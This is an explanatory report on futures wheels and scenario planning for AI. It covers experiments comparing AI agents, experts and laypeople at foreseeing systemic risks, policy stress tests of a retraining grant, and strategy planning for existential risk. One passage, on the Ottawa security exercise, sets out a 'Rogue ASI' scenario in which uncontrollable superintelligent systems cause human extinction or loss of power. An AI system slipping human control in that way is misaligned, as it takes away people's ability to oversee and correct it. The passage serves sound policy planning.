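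Another chain began with AI tutors. If lessons can adapt to each child, more families might teach their children at home. Children would then share fewer experiences with people unlike themselves, and society could split further into separate groups. Participants also saw benefits, and one described how AI tools had helped a child with learning difficulties advance at their own pace. A wheel would have put this benefit and the loss of shared schooling on one page, so a schools minister could see that both come from AI tutoring.

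Their judgements about current products soon became outdated. The report, published in February 2025, called early attempts to sell AI agents embarrassingly bad, but its conclusion already noted that debate had moved on to agents and energy use. The Last Masters problem was less likely to become outdated because it does not depend on how well any particular product worked in 2024. Most of the recommendations were general, such as better digital literacy and more public discussion, but the group also wanted publicly funded AI as an alternative to the large companies' systems.

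The Global AI Dialogues involved 284 members of the public, instead of invited specialists, in Germany, Nigeria, Japan, India, Mexico and Bolivia. The organisers held the dialogues because, in their view, experts dominate the debate about AI policy while ordinary people have to adapt to the results. *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues* (Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues, 2025) covers the sessions in Nigeria, Japan and Germany, which took place in July and August 2024 and lasted either 3.5 or 6 hours. *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures for the Use of genAI* (Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags, 2025) extends the work to all six countries.

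Zhou and colleagues cite these dialogues as a successful use of the futures wheel with more than 250 people, and as one reason they chose the method. The dialogues are good evidence that people without technical training can take part in such an exercise in very different countries, but not that the consequences they named will happen or that the wheel drew out more of them than an ordinary discussion would have.

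Inviting people from different backgrounds may matter more than the shape of the diagram. The British wheel is based on a country with a large professional class, income tax on most wages and a welfare system. A group of British officials might overlook that, in a country where many people work informally, lost jobs might hardly change income tax receipts and the burden could fall on relatives who support the unemployed.

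### Timing

Glenn accepts that a wheel can make the timing of effects unclear. Each ring represents a causal step, and some steps are much faster than others, but readers easily mistake the rings for a timeline. In the table, falling tax receipts and a shortage of experienced staff are both third-order consequences. Income tax receipts would drop within months of mass redundancies. The staff shortage would take years to appear, because the beginners whom firms did not hire in 2029 would not have become experts by 2030 anyway.

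Adding dates would have revealed a weak point in the British scenario. AI can't automate most remote work until 2029, yet by 2030 the collapse in junior hiring is already causing shortages as experienced people leave. This is hard to believe unless hiring fell well before 2029 or many experts leave early. The ministry should probably expect the shortage in the mid-2030s, after the surge in unemployment, so it has time to protect some training posts.

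Pacinelli's *The Futures Polygon* proposes that a panel estimate the reaction time of each effect, meaning how long it would take to show its first signs. The organisers then draw a line from the centre for each effect, with a length proportional to that time, and add a circle to mark the average. Effects with short lines need an early response. A group without a panel can write a range of years beside each effect instead.

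### Feedback loops

Critics also object that a wheel only traces effects outwards, while social effects often feed back into their causes. In the British scenario, unemployment reduces consumer spending. Firms that lose customers may then cut more jobs, which would reduce spending again and turn the chain into a loop, though the narrative doesn't describe this last step.

A feedback loop can add a lot to total job losses. Suppose that for every 100 jobs lost directly to AI, weaker spending leads to the loss of another 30. Losing those 30 leads to 9 more, and so on, and the total approaches 100 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 143. A ministry that counted only the jobs lost directly to AI would miss the other 43, almost a third of the total.

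A futures wheel can show feedback loops if the group draws arrows back towards the centre. Glenn counts the discovery of loops among the method's strengths. In his example, more highways lead to more drivers, more congestion and then still more highways. The wheel can't be used to calculate how strong a loop is or when it stops. For that, Glenn recommends using the wheel as the first sketch of a formal model of the system.

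### Likelihoods

Under the unanimity rule, a group can agree that an effect is plausible even if everyone thinks it has only a 5 per cent chance of happening. Pacinelli developed the futures polygon to add probabilities to the wheel. Once the group has finished its wheel, the same people or a new panel use the Delphi technique to estimate the probability that each effect will occur by a set date. They see the spread of answers, and the reasons for them, before revising their own.

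The organisers draw evenly spaced lines from the centre, one for each effect, with each line's length proportional to the panel's middle estimate. They then join the ends of the lines to form a polygon, in which likely effects appear as spikes and unlikely ones as dents. Pacinelli also suggests that the more of the surrounding circle the polygon fills, the more probable the wheel's effects are overall.

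The polygon's shape is useful, but its area can mislead because it depends on the order of the effects. If four effects have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the polygon is almost three times as large when the two likely effects are next to each other as when likely and unlikely effects alternate. Organisers should compare the individual lines or list the numbers instead.

The estimates may be inconsistent with one another. If tax receipts can fall only because unemployment rises, a fall in receipts cannot be more likely than a rise in unemployment. People who judge one entry at a time can easily give estimates that violate this rule. Pacinelli acknowledges that panels find it very difficult to give consistent estimates of how likely one event is if another occurs. Cross-impact analysis, in which experts judge how each event would affect the chances of every other, is designed for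 such connections, but he notes that most versions also produce inconsistent probabilities.

Glenn suggests a simpler online version, in which an international panel names consequences in several rounds and the organisers draw larger ovals around those that more people named. The size of an oval doesn't measure how likely an effect is, so an obvious but unlikely effect would get a larger oval than a likely one that only a specialist, such as a tax inspector, would think of.

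Probabilities cannot make up for an important entry missing from the wheel. Economists tend to list economic effects, so in the late 1970s Glenn began using a second version of the wheel that requires the group to consider a fixed set of areas, such as politics, culture, education and the environment. The labour ministry should probably make this change first, since four of the five rows in its wheel are about firms, jobs or money. An entry for family life might start with parents who both lose remote jobs and have to move to find in-person work. The ministry could then ask a panel for probabilities only where they would change a decision. For falling tax receipts, the panel would need to give nine estimates, one for each link in the three chains, and judge how much the chains depend on one another.

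## What do experts, laypeople and AI systems each foresee?

AI systems can fill in a futures wheel much faster than people can, so researchers have begun to compare the results. In the main comparison so far, AI agents listed more risks than people did and described them on the scale of whole societies. The risks people listed were mostly closer to daily life, and raters thought these more likely to happen. Specialists then added dangers that the agents had missed. The researchers counted and rated the entries but did not check them against later events.

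Most of the evidence comes from three experiments published in 2026 by overlapping teams at Nokia Bell Labs, an industrial research laboratory. Daniele Quercia worked on all three, and one experiment reuses risks collected in another's workshops, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experiments would be.

### How the agents drew their wheels

*Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) covers four uses of AI at different stages of maturity. Companion chatbots already had many users. A soft toy that answers children's questions about science was on sale in a test version. Griefbots, which imitate a dead relative using old messages and recordings, were in small trials. A "death app", which would match people considering assisted dying with providers, was only a concept. Earlier researchers had advised against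 simulating the effects of technologies this immature, because people struggle to imagine them. Fröhling and colleagues wanted to know whether AI agents could imagine them better.

Each wheel had six agents, all using the same language model, OpenAI's small and cheap GPT-4.1 mini. Each agent had a different attitude to AI: alarmed, skeptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic or enthusiastic. They worked in four steps, without seeing each other's answers.

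1. Each agent filled in the first two rings of a wheel.
2. In a third round, it extended each chain to a "systemic" consequence and one significant impact.
3. It labelled its own systemic consequences as risks, benefits or unclear.
4. A language model combined the six lists of risks and removed duplicates.

In a pilot where the agents had no assigned attitudes, more than 90 per cent of the third-round consequences were risks. When the researchers assigned attitudes, the pessimistic agents produced mostly risks and the optimistic ones produced more benefits. The balance between good and bad effects therefore depended heavily on which attitudes the researchers chose, and is weak evidence about the technology.

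The researchers ran the whole procedure 30 times for each use. The average number of consequences per run ranged from 86 for the toy to 110 for the griefbot. The toy's consequences included 32 risks, or 27 after removing duplicates, and the griefbot's included 58, or 47 after removing duplicates. When the researchers pooled the runs, they found few new risks after about the twentieth. This suggests that more runs with the same instructions would find few new risks, but not that the agents had already found most of the risks.

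The shortened lists are still repetitive because the model removed only entries with exactly the same meaning. Of the 21 chatbot risks the researchers published, 12 mention mental health or mental healthcare. One is a global rise in mental health emergencies, and another is widespread mental health decline that burdens healthcare systems. A human editor would probably merge several of these, which would shrink the agents' lead in numbers.

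### What counted as systemic

The researchers adapted their definition of a systemic consequence from the code of practice for the EU's AI Act. Roughly, a consequence is systemic if it can spread at scale and significantly affects international markets, public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

They recruited 290 raters through Prolific, a website that finds study participants. These "domain experts" were decision-makers, designers, developers, lawyers and health professionals who used AI at work and said they were familiar with risk assessment. One group of 170 rated 110 of the risks written by the AI agents, and another 120 raters rated 89 risks written by people. Raters saw each risk on a card with its impact and the definition of "systemic", and did not know whether a person or an AI had written the risk. They accepted 103 of the 110 AI-written risks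 as systemic.

The agents' third-round instructions contained much the same definition, so a high score partly shows that the model followed its instructions. The raters also had to pass a comprehension check by agreeing with the researchers that a particular risk was systemic. The check removed people who had misunderstood the definition, but it may also have removed some who applied it more strictly.

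Wording probably helped too. One list originally contained both "Social support networks weaken" and "Traditional social support networks weaken globally". The researchers treated these as duplicates, but the second sounds more systemic. An agent can make almost any harm sound larger by adding "globally", without explaining how it would spread.

Seven specialists, whom the researchers call domain leaders, were harder to convince. In long interviews, they assessed the agents' risks for the toy, the griefbot and the death app, and each accepted between 53 and 92 per cent of the risks as systemic. For the death app alone, one leader accepted 58 per cent and another 92 per cent. Because two specialists can differ this much over the same list, a difference of a few percentage points between groups means little.

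### How people's lists differed

On a website, 42 experts and 42 laypeople in the United States filled in futures wheels. Each expert worked on a topic in their own field, with teachers on the toy, psychologists on the griefbot, and doctors and nurses on the death app. In each group, 24 people worked without AI and 18 could ask it for suggestions. Everyone worked alone, although a wheel is usually a group exercise, so the results do not show what people might have found through discussion.

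Without AI, the experts listed 7 to 17 distinct risks per use and the laypeople 14 to 20. The agents listed 25 to 32. The table shows the share of each list that raters judged systemic.

| AI use | AI agents | Experts without AI | Laypeople without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI toy | 100% | 40% | 43% |
| Griefbot | 97% | 12% | 43% |
| Death app | 92% | 100% | 50% |

The difference between experts and laypeople depends on the subject. The psychologists listed 17 risks of griefbots, but only two counted as systemic, perhaps because psychologists usually think about individual patients. The doctors and nurses listed only seven risks of the death app, but all seven counted as systemic. Six people produced each list, so one unusual participant could change the share of systemic risks a lot.

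For all three uses, the laypeople listed more risks than the experts did, and their risks were spread more evenly over political, economic, social, technological, environmental and legal subjects. An organiser who invites only experts may therefore miss some of the risks that the public would mention.

Raters judged the risks humans foresaw to be more likely and more severe than those the agents foresaw, but less novel. On a scale from 1 to 5, the humans' risks mostly scored between 1 and 2.3 for novelty and originality. The agents' average for novelty ranged from 2.64 for the chatbot to 2.99 for the griefbot. These averages are below the neutral point of 3, so on average the raters did not agree that even the agents' risks were new to them.

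The groups also differed in the kinds of risk they named. Social risks made up between 42 and 78 per cent of the agents' lists. Most of the rest were legal, and none were environmental. Social risks made up even more of what people wrote, 86 per cent for the chatbot and 89 per cent for the griefbot, and people named no political or economic risks.

The agents tended to write about administrative problems, such as overloaded courts, fragmented regulations and falling market confidence. Laypeople wrote about individuals who lose a job or can no longer tell what is real. A justice ministry planning for overloaded courts also needs to know what would bring people to court, and the laypeople's entries come closer to showing that.

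AI suggestions made people's lists of risks longer. Experts who could ask for suggestions produced 23 to 32 risks per use, about as many as the agents. The effect on the share of systemic risks is less clear, because Fröhling and colleagues report conflicting figures. They write in their results that 43 to 63 per cent of the AI-assisted risks were systemic, but give the lowest share as 24 per cent in their introduction and chart. If the lower figure is right, people with AI help may mostly have added more of the same kinds of risks they would have listed anyway.

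### What the specialists rejected and added

The seven leaders reviewed 85 of the agents' risks. They rejected some as too general, such as data breaches, which can happen with any AI system. They rejected others because the link to the product was too weak. One leader, for example, doubted that griefbots could cause a collapse of social cohesion. They found others too vague to assess, such as "changes in family values". They also rejected some harms that would stay within families and some entries that sounded like benefits.

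They then added 19 risks of their own. A child might tell the toy about abuse without any school or police officer hearing of it. Children might grieve when the manufacturer discontinued a toy they loved. Discarded toys would also add to electronic waste, a kind of environmental effect missing from the agents' lists. A griefbot might take over funeral arrangements that families and religious communities used to make. The death app might open a grey market in drugs, or steer women with little access to care towards assisted dying.

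Most of these additions begin with one person in a specific situation. Someone who imagines the child speaking to the toy soon asks who else is listening. The agents' entries usually begin with a whole population, so that question does not come up. Fröhling and colleagues suggest that future agents should start with individual experiences and work up to society, and should consider how disadvantages such as poverty and discrimination combine.

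The leaders still found the agents' lists useful and described them as broad. One said that a few of the risks had never occurred to them in that form, and several liked not having to start with a blank page. But the group was small, and two of its members came from an internal mailing list at the researchers' own organisation and recommended the others. The leaders might also have thought of the same risks if they had first drawn a wheel themselves.

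### Who thinks more systemically?

Govers and colleagues noticed the opposite pattern in workshops that tested AI help in team brainstorming. The risks people raised were more systemic and longer-term, while the AI's were mostly about what the model could or could not do. The researchers formed this impression by reading the entries, without a count like the one in the wheel experiment, but it casts doubt on a general rule that AI takes the wider view.

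The instructions probably explain much of the conflict. Govers and colleagues built their tool around a list of known risks from language models. They also asked participants to act as developers and describe each risk precisely enough for another developer to fix it. The agents in the wheel experiment were instructed to write about markets and societies. Both AI tools used models from the GPT-4.1 family, so differences between the models are a less likely explanation.

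If an AI lists only technical faults, it makes sense for an organiser to change the instructions before concluding that the model cannot foresee anything else. Likewise, an official asked for "risks we can fix this year" will leave out slow changes in family life, even if she has thought about them.

Better instructions might also lead models to list more environmental effects. Fröhling and colleagues tried three models at the generation stage, and environmental effects were almost absent from the output of all three, even though the larger GPT-5 produced about 122 consequences per run, compared with 81 for GPT-4.1 mini. The researchers propose asking for each category by name, giving the model technical documents to consult, and adding agents with different occupations. They had not yet tested these changes.

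### Where a network of agents helps

Zhou and colleagues gave their agents occupations and family roles instead of attitudes. They began with five roles: developer, designer, decision-maker, end user and regulator. A language model played each role and listed others whom a companion chatbot would affect, then played those roles and listed more, and so on. The network included a parent, a clinical pharmacist and a policymaker. Agents passed the risks they identified along the links, so each could build on what its neighbours had written.

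The researchers compared several network shapes. The most successful was a "small world", which has tight clusters of related roles and a few links between distant clusters. They also ranked the risks by who had raised them. One ranking used betweenness, a measure of how often a role lies on the shortest path between two others. A parent, for example, may connect the family to schools and doctors, and so notice a problem that someone in only one cluster would miss.

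Five raters scored the risks for general quality and for novelty. The table gives the results on a five-point scale, using the betweenness ranking for all the networks.

| Method | General quality | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 3.29 | 2.32 |
| Several agents without a designed network | 3.72 | 2.98 |
| Small world, five fixed roles | 3.19 | 2.36 |
| Random network, expanded roles | 3.78 | 3.22 |
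| Small world, expanded roles | 3.99 | 3.48 |

In Zhou and colleagues' results, the number of roles appears to matter more than the small-world structure they emphasise. With only five roles, the small-world network did no better than a single prompt. Expanding the set of roles raised the small-world network's novelty score by 1.12 points. Among networks with expanded roles, replacing random links with a small-world structure added only 0.26. A team with little time should therefore start by asking who else the product would affect, which requires no software.

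The novelty scores have a more serious limit, because the researchers scored only the AI output that matched one of 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had already written in workshops. Any AI risk that no practitioner had thought of was left out, so the comparison cannot show whether the agents found anything that people had missed. The highest novelty score went to a warning about unhealthy over-reliance on the chatbot, from the agent playing a parent. The practitioners had also written about over-reliance, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research had described it.

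Only 108 of the practitioners' 244 risks (44 per cent) matched any of the AI output. Some of the other 136 may have been trivial or oddly worded, but an organisation that replaced the workshops with these AI systems would have missed them.

### Starting a team with a list

Zhou and colleagues then gave each of the 11 teams of young chatbot users a list of risks from either an AI or practitioners. Both lists had the same number of risks. Teams that read the AI list averaged 21.1 risks on their futures wheels, while those that read the practitioners' list averaged 15.6. The whole difference came in the outer rings. Teams with the AI list averaged 8.7 risks in the second ring and 7.2 in the third, compared with 5.2 in each for the other teams.

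The researchers conclude that the AI list helped people think further ahead instead of using up their energy on obvious effects. This would be valuable, since most groups run out of ideas in the outer rings of a futures wheel. But the kinds of risk the teams wrote down suggest another explanation.

| Kind of risk, average per team | After the practitioners' list | After the AI list |
|---|---|---|
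| Human–computer interaction | 6.0 | 8.2 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| AI failures and limitations | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Privacy and security | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The AI list began with a chatbot that misses signs of a crisis, misapplies therapy methods and gives bad health advice. It also included system overload and staff who fear for their jobs. Teams that read it wrote more about AI failures and economic harm. The practitioners' list began with hacking and data breaches, and teams that read it wrote slightly more about privacy and security. The teams may therefore have anchored on what they had just read, whoever wrote it. The match is close but not exact, because the practitioners' list also included false answers and barriers to new companies.

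Zhou and colleagues think the practitioners' list anchored the control teams to conventional risks, while the AI list encouraged exploration. Because no team started without a list, the experiment cannot show whether the AI list helped, the practitioners' list held people back, or both.

The experiment was also small, and the researchers call some differences significant without giving a statistical test or the spread between teams. They counted and classified the 204 risks but didn't report whether the extra ones were plausible, so a long third ring could contain careful reasoning or a series of weak guesses.

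### When AI help comes late

Govers and colleagues instead advise people to think first and turn to AI when they get stuck. They first developed their tool in five workshops with 28 people. An early version offered an idea every five to seven minutes, and participants found it intrusive and patronising. The final version gave hints only when asked. It could also sort ideas into groups, refine them and find real incidents in which AI had caused harm.

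In the ten test workshops, teams assessed either a companion chatbot or a system that helps allocate kidneys for transplant. For each product, half the teams had the AI tool. The table shows how many entries they produced in total.

| Entries | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidney system, with AI | Kidney system, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
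| Mitigations | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| Total | 242 | 163 | 138 | 98 |

Teams with AI produced 48 per cent more entries for the chatbot. For the kidney system, the researchers report an increase of 22 per cent, but the counts in their table imply 41 per cent. The number of risks rose much less than the total, by 20 per cent for the chatbot and 10 per cent for the kidney system. The tool helped teams most with benefits and measures to reduce harm, so the increase in total entries overstates how many more risks they found.

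Five experts scored each entry. For the chatbot, they rated entries from teams with AI as more plausible, more likely and easier to use, with more serious risks and more effective mitigations. The risks were no more novel, at 1.83 against 1.80 on a three-point scale. For the kidney system, teams with AI found risks more specific to the product and suggested better mitigations, but most other scores hardly differed. Govers and colleagues think AI amplifies knowledge a team already has. Most people can judge a suggestion about a chatbot, but few can judge one about kidney matching.

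Across both products, teams with AI had 380 entries and teams without it had 261. Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from AI, so people on the AI teams must have written at least 285 entries, still more than the teams without it. This counts against the fear that people stop thinking once a machine can do it for them, although some of the 285 may have begun as AI hints.

Govers and colleagues compared the futures wheel, empathy mapping (in which a team describes what one affected person sees, hears, thinks and feels) and unstructured brainstorming. They ran six chatbot workshops and four kidney workshops, only one for each combination of product, method and AI help. The effect of a talkative team could therefore be mistaken for an effect of the tool, however many ratings that team's ideas received. The same caution applies to their finding that the futures wheel and empathy mapping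 clearly beat unstructured brainstorming on the chatbot.

Participants described some harmful effects themselves. One said the team became less critical of the AI's answers when time was short. Another wondered whether the group would have had different ideas without it. Most teams wanted to write their own ideas first and were happiest to hand sorting and note-taking to the AI.

Working with AI also made people less anxious about being responsible for the chatbot they were assessing (1.77 against 2.47 on a five-point scale) and more comfortable about using it or recommending it to a friend or relative (2.74 against 1.97). Govers and colleagues count this as a benefit, because people who feel in control may work more confidently on risks. A regulator might be less pleased, because the teams with AI had listed more than twice as many benefits and so may have become more favourable to the product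 without understanding its dangers any better.

### Stories written by the public and with AI

A list of risks does not show how one event leads to the next, so some researchers ask members of the public to write scenarios. Fröhling and colleagues cite Kimon Kieslich and co-authors, who use such stories to collect views of AI risks from different parts of society. Fröhling's team classes this work with other participatory methods that provide rich context but take a lot of time and money. The laypeople in the team's own study had only short boxes to fill in. Their entries were blunt and personal, but with a few pages they might have traced the consequences as far as courts and public budgets.

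Fröhling and colleagues justify their experiment with a 2025 review by Camilo Sanchez and co-authors, which found that research on human–computer interaction usually stays close to what seems technically plausible today when it deals with the future. Researchers rarely looked 10 to 50 years ahead and seldom followed effects from one area of society to another. Laypeople who write about the near future and their own lives are therefore doing roughly what many specialists do.

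Language models can also write the stories. Fröhling and colleagues describe work in which models wrote short stories about how a technology might affect vulnerable groups, so that designers would think about what matters to those groups. In another case, adding generative AI to scenario writing brought in more varied perspectives and stimulated debate. Such stories are modestly useful because designers can react to them and correct them, but it would be risky to treat them as evidence of what the group thinks. Zhou and colleagues warn that simulated members of marginalised communities may be caricatures, because the models learned from biased text.

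### What do more entries prove?

Suppose a new product will have ten indirect effects. A group of people lists 15 effects and gets four right, while a set of AI agents lists 47 and gets six right. The agents find two more real effects, but they also raise 41 false alarms, compared with 11 from the people. The longer list is better if watching for an effect takes almost no effort, and worse if each entry needs a week of an expert's time. The three experiments measured how many effects were listed, but not how many of them were right.

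Ratings of likelihood do not fill this gap, because raters can share the writers' mistakes. A risk may seem likely just because people have often read about it. This may be partly why raters scored human-written risks high for likelihood and low for novelty. Raters may also reject an unfamiliar risk that would have been the most useful entry.

Language models are especially prone to listing familiar risks because they learn from what people have already written. A model that lists loneliness as a risk of companion chatbots may be repeating a published debate rather than anticipating anything. Fröhling and colleagues say in one passage that agents can surface risks nobody has categorised before, but concede in another that the agents' risks are rearrangements of what others have anticipated, not true unknowns. The novelty ratings fit the second statement better. A rearrangement can still help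 a team that does not know the literature.

If many organisations start from lists generated by similar models, they may also all prepare for overloaded courts and fragmented regulations and all overlook electronic waste. Fröhling and colleagues call this a "meta-systemic risk". Different groups of people also have blind spots, but they are less likely to share them.

All three research teams answer these objections by limiting what the AI does. Fröhling and colleagues want agents to widen the search and people to judge plausibility and supply context. Zhou and colleagues want organisers to use their tool before a workshop, partly to find out whom to invite. They say nobody should give its output to a regulator in place of evidence from affected people. Govers and colleagues would keep AI in the background until a group runs out of ideas, and give it more to do when the group sorts its entries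 and looks for mitigations.

Their advice conflicts on whether people should see an AI list at the start. Starting with one may prompt a team to work on the outer rings, but the team can then no longer find out what it would have written alone. A labour ministry drawing a wheel about the end of junior hiring could avoid this by asking each participant to fill in the first two rings privately. It would then show everyone the agents' list, let them add to their wheels in a different colour to mark the later ideas, and ask people who know the affected trades to strike out implausible entries.

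The ministry could also turn a few entries from each source into dated predictions that can be checked. For example, the agents' griefbot list includes courts worldwide becoming overloaded by lawsuits over AI avatars. The ministry could rewrite this as a number of cases in one country by 2030. After several such exercises, it would know whether its officials, the public or the agents had been right more often, and on which subjects.

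## How are AI scenarios used to test policies and plans?

Planners use stress tests to find where a policy fails, then change it so that it works in more scenarios. They watch signposts to judge when to change it again. Governments usually run stress tests in workshops. Researchers also use scenarios to compare whole strategies, and some have players act out the scenarios to test a policy against opponents who respond to it.

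### The stress test, step by step

The Government Office for Science's *Policy Stress-testing* (2024) is a worksheet for a workshop that lasts just under two and a half hours.

1. State the question that the workshop has to answer (5 minutes).
2. Introduce the scenarios, with a one-page handout for each (20 minutes).
3. Explain the policy and what it is meant to achieve (10 minutes). Participants can add options of their own.
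4. Test the policy (60 minutes). Ideally, one group works on each scenario and judges whether the policy is robust, redundant or in need of modification.
5. Compare the results in a table of policies and scenarios, and pick out the most and least successful options (30 minutes).
6. Agree which options to take forward and what needs more work (10 minutes).

The groups may invent new policies during the test, but they may not alter a scenario to make a policy work better. Otherwise, a group that likes retraining could make it appear to work in any scenario by assuming that new office jobs will appear. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) warns of confirmation bias in these exercises and advises planners to ask what might break the policy. Someone who did not design the policy can probably answer this best.

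The Government Office for Science's table template, *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024), replaces the verdict "redundant" with "will not work". A team should use both verdicts because they call for different responses. A ministry can save the money it would spend on an unnecessary policy, but it must find a substitute for one that fails.

### A retraining grant in five futures

Suppose the labour ministry offers a grant to office workers who lose their jobs to AI. The grant pays for a six-month course that leads to another office job. The ministry wants most trainees to be in steady work at close to their old pay within a year. The table's second column summarises the job market in each of the Government Office for Science's 2026 scenarios, and the verdicts apply to this imaginary grant.

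| Scenario | Prospects for displaced office workers | Verdict | Change that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Few lose their jobs, but firms hire fewer juniors, and people who change careers often earn much less | Modify | Admit people who never got a first job, and top up low wages for a time |
| Open Frontier | Layoffs reach some middle managers, and most people find new work, often at much lower pay | Modify | Top up wages, and favour people who would struggle to find work alone |
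| Augmented Growth | Many new jobs appear in integrating and overseeing AI, and real wages rise | Robust | Update the courses every year |
| Transformation Economy | Half find no new job, and the new roles mostly need manual skill, physical presence or human contact | Will not work | Pay for courses in care and construction, and cover living costs |
| Take-Off | Half find no new job, and most people can add little to office work | Will not work | Replace most of the grant with income support |

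In Slow Burn, the grant's main fault is that it covers only "displaced" workers. A graduate who cannot find work has not lost a job, so the ministry would turn away some of the people AI has harmed most.

The ministry might not notice that the training grant had failed in Transformation Economy. Suppose 100,000 office workers lose their jobs and only 50,000 posts are open to them. The ministry trains 40,000 of the workers, and 28,000 (70 per cent) find work. The other 60,000 compete for the remaining 22,000 posts, so only 37 per cent succeed. Comparing these two rates would make the grant look very successful, although 50,000 people would have found work without it. Training would raise the total only if employers could not otherwise fill their posts.

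A revised grant could admit first-time jobseekers, cover manual and care work as well as office work, and add wage top-ups and living costs once unemployment passes a set level. With these changes, it should work in the first three scenarios and help somewhat in Transformation Economy. The extra payments would cost little in Augmented Growth, because unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, however, claims would rise as tax receipts fell, so the ministry would have to arrange the money beforehand.

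No version of the grant solves the problem in the Take-Off scenario, where the ministry needs a separate plan for people who can no longer earn a living from their work.

A team that tests a plan against only some scenarios will miss the failures that the others would have revealed. Britain's Department of Health and Social Care, for example, used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. Those three can't show how a hospital plan that counts on savings from AI would fare if AI progress slowed.

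The Government Office for Science recommends two exercises besides the stress test. In backcasting, planners describe the future they want in 2030 and work backwards to today, separating the steps they control from those they can only influence. In the second, they add a shock to a scenario and ask whether it makes another scenario more likely. A severe chip shortage in Transformation Economy, for example, would slow automation and could push the country towards Augmented Growth, where scarce computing power helps keep people in work. The labour ministry would have more time to set up its courses.

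### Three signposts

Planners also need to know which scenario the world is approaching. The British scenarios contain few dated events, but enough for three signposts.

| Signpost | Reading | Scenarios it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Market value of the leading AI developers in 2028 | A sharp fall that spreads to the wider market | Slow Burn, Open Frontier |
| | No such fall | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy, Take-Off |
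| Lag of the best open-weight models behind the best closed ones at the end of 2029 | Very small | Open Frontier |
| | Smaller than in 2026, but still clear | Slow Burn, Augmented Growth |
| | About 18 months | Transformation Economy |
| | Growing, because the main developers have stopped publishing models | Take-Off |
| Share of office workers laid off from 2029 onwards who find new jobs | Most, often at lower pay | Slow Burn, Open Frontier |
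| | Most, while real wages rise | Augmented Growth |
| | About half | Transformation Economy, Take-Off |

The first signpost gives the earliest warning but is the least reliable, since share prices can fall for reasons unrelated to AI. Rapid technical progress before 2029 would be compatible with all five scenarios, because progress in the two slow ones slows down only after 2028.

The third signpost matters most to the grant, but it comes late. If the ministry waited a year to see whether people laid off in mid-2029 had found work, it would not know until mid-2030. It could instead count how many were working again after three months. It should also compare office workers with builders and carers, because an ordinary recession would hurt all of them, whereas jobs that need physical presence are fairly stable in the Transformation Economy scenario.

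DPMC advises planners to decide in advance how a policy would change and what event would trigger the change. For example, the ministry might decide now that if fewer than 40 per cent of office workers laid off in early 2029 are working again after three months, the grant will switch to care and construction courses. It would then be harder for officials to explain away a low figure.

### A security exercise in Ottawa

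In March 2025, about 30 people spent a day in Ottawa discussing what AI might mean for national security by 2030. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. Participants included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

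The scenarios in Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios* are based on three variables: how fast AI improves, how reliably people can control it, and how many developers are at or near the frontier.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | About today's level, but easier to control | Misuse | Promote adoption, strengthen cyber defences |
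| Precarious Precipice | Advanced, but below AGI | People gradually lose influence over decisions | Manage disruption, coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligent systems | War driven by AI | Cooperate to reduce the risk of conflict |
| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligent system | Global tyranny | Cooperate so that the system serves humanity |
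| Rogue ASI | One or more uncontrollable superintelligent systems | Human extinction or loss of power | Cooperate to prevent such systems |

Superintelligence appears in three of the five scenarios because the organisers wanted to examine neglected dangers. The main recommendation is that governments start preparing now for a full range of futures, including one in which a company or state builds AGI or superintelligence within five years.

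The more specific recommendations include limits on AI that could help people make biological or cyber weapons, arms-control agreements between the leading AI powers, and checks to prevent a chief executive, political leader or country from seizing control through AI. The most drastic is to stop anyone from building AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate decision-making process finds the global risk tolerable.

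The Ottawa table matches a response to each scenario, whereas a stress test would try each response in every scenario. Such a test would quickly expose a conflict between AI Stall, where faster adoption is the remedy, and Precarious Precipice, where excessive adoption is part of the danger. Cass-Beggs and da Mota partly resolve this by proposing limits in particular areas, such as nuclear launch decisions, critical infrastructure and personal companionship. Stronger cyber defences would be useful in several scenarios, so a government could start on them without knowing which one to expect.

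Canada could not carry out the most ambitious recommendations alone, because they depend on the countries where the leading developers are based. The two authors think that if the United States and China refuse to cooperate, other governments should prepare agreements that the AI powers could join later.

### Comparing strategies against existential risk

An existential risk is a threat of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Katzke, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that people working on such risks from AI should compare their strategies across scenarios, because neither experts nor skilled forecasters can reliably predict which one will occur. In one forecasting tournament, the two groups still disagreed about the risk of extinction from AI after months of debate.

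Katzke's method begins with "strategic parameters", features of the world that determine which strategies could work. Two of them are the time until AGI and the difficulty of making AI safe. If each has three possible values, they form a grid of nine scenarios, and a planner can judge a strategy in each one.

The grid can reveal effects that planners miss when they consider each parameter alone. For example, someone who prefers AGI in 20 years to AGI in five might support delaying it. But if safety turned out to be easy, AGI might do more good than harm, and delay would postpone its benefits. Katzke finds that a study by Hua and Belfield, on whether EU competition law would still work as AI advances, could miss such effects. The study's five variables had 486 combinations, too many to examine by hand, so it judged the law against one variable at a time.

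Planners can compare strategies by asking whether each one blocks a particular route to catastrophe, called a threat model. They can also ask whether it advances a "theory of victory", an account of how humanity avoids catastrophe. Katzke thinks theories of victory may be more useful, because it is easier to plan for one outcome than to avoid many. A theory of victory must also be sustainable. A strategy that held the risk at 1 per cent a year would still leave a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63). If the risk started at 1 per cent and fell by a tenth every year, the total would stay below 10 per cent no matter how many years passed.

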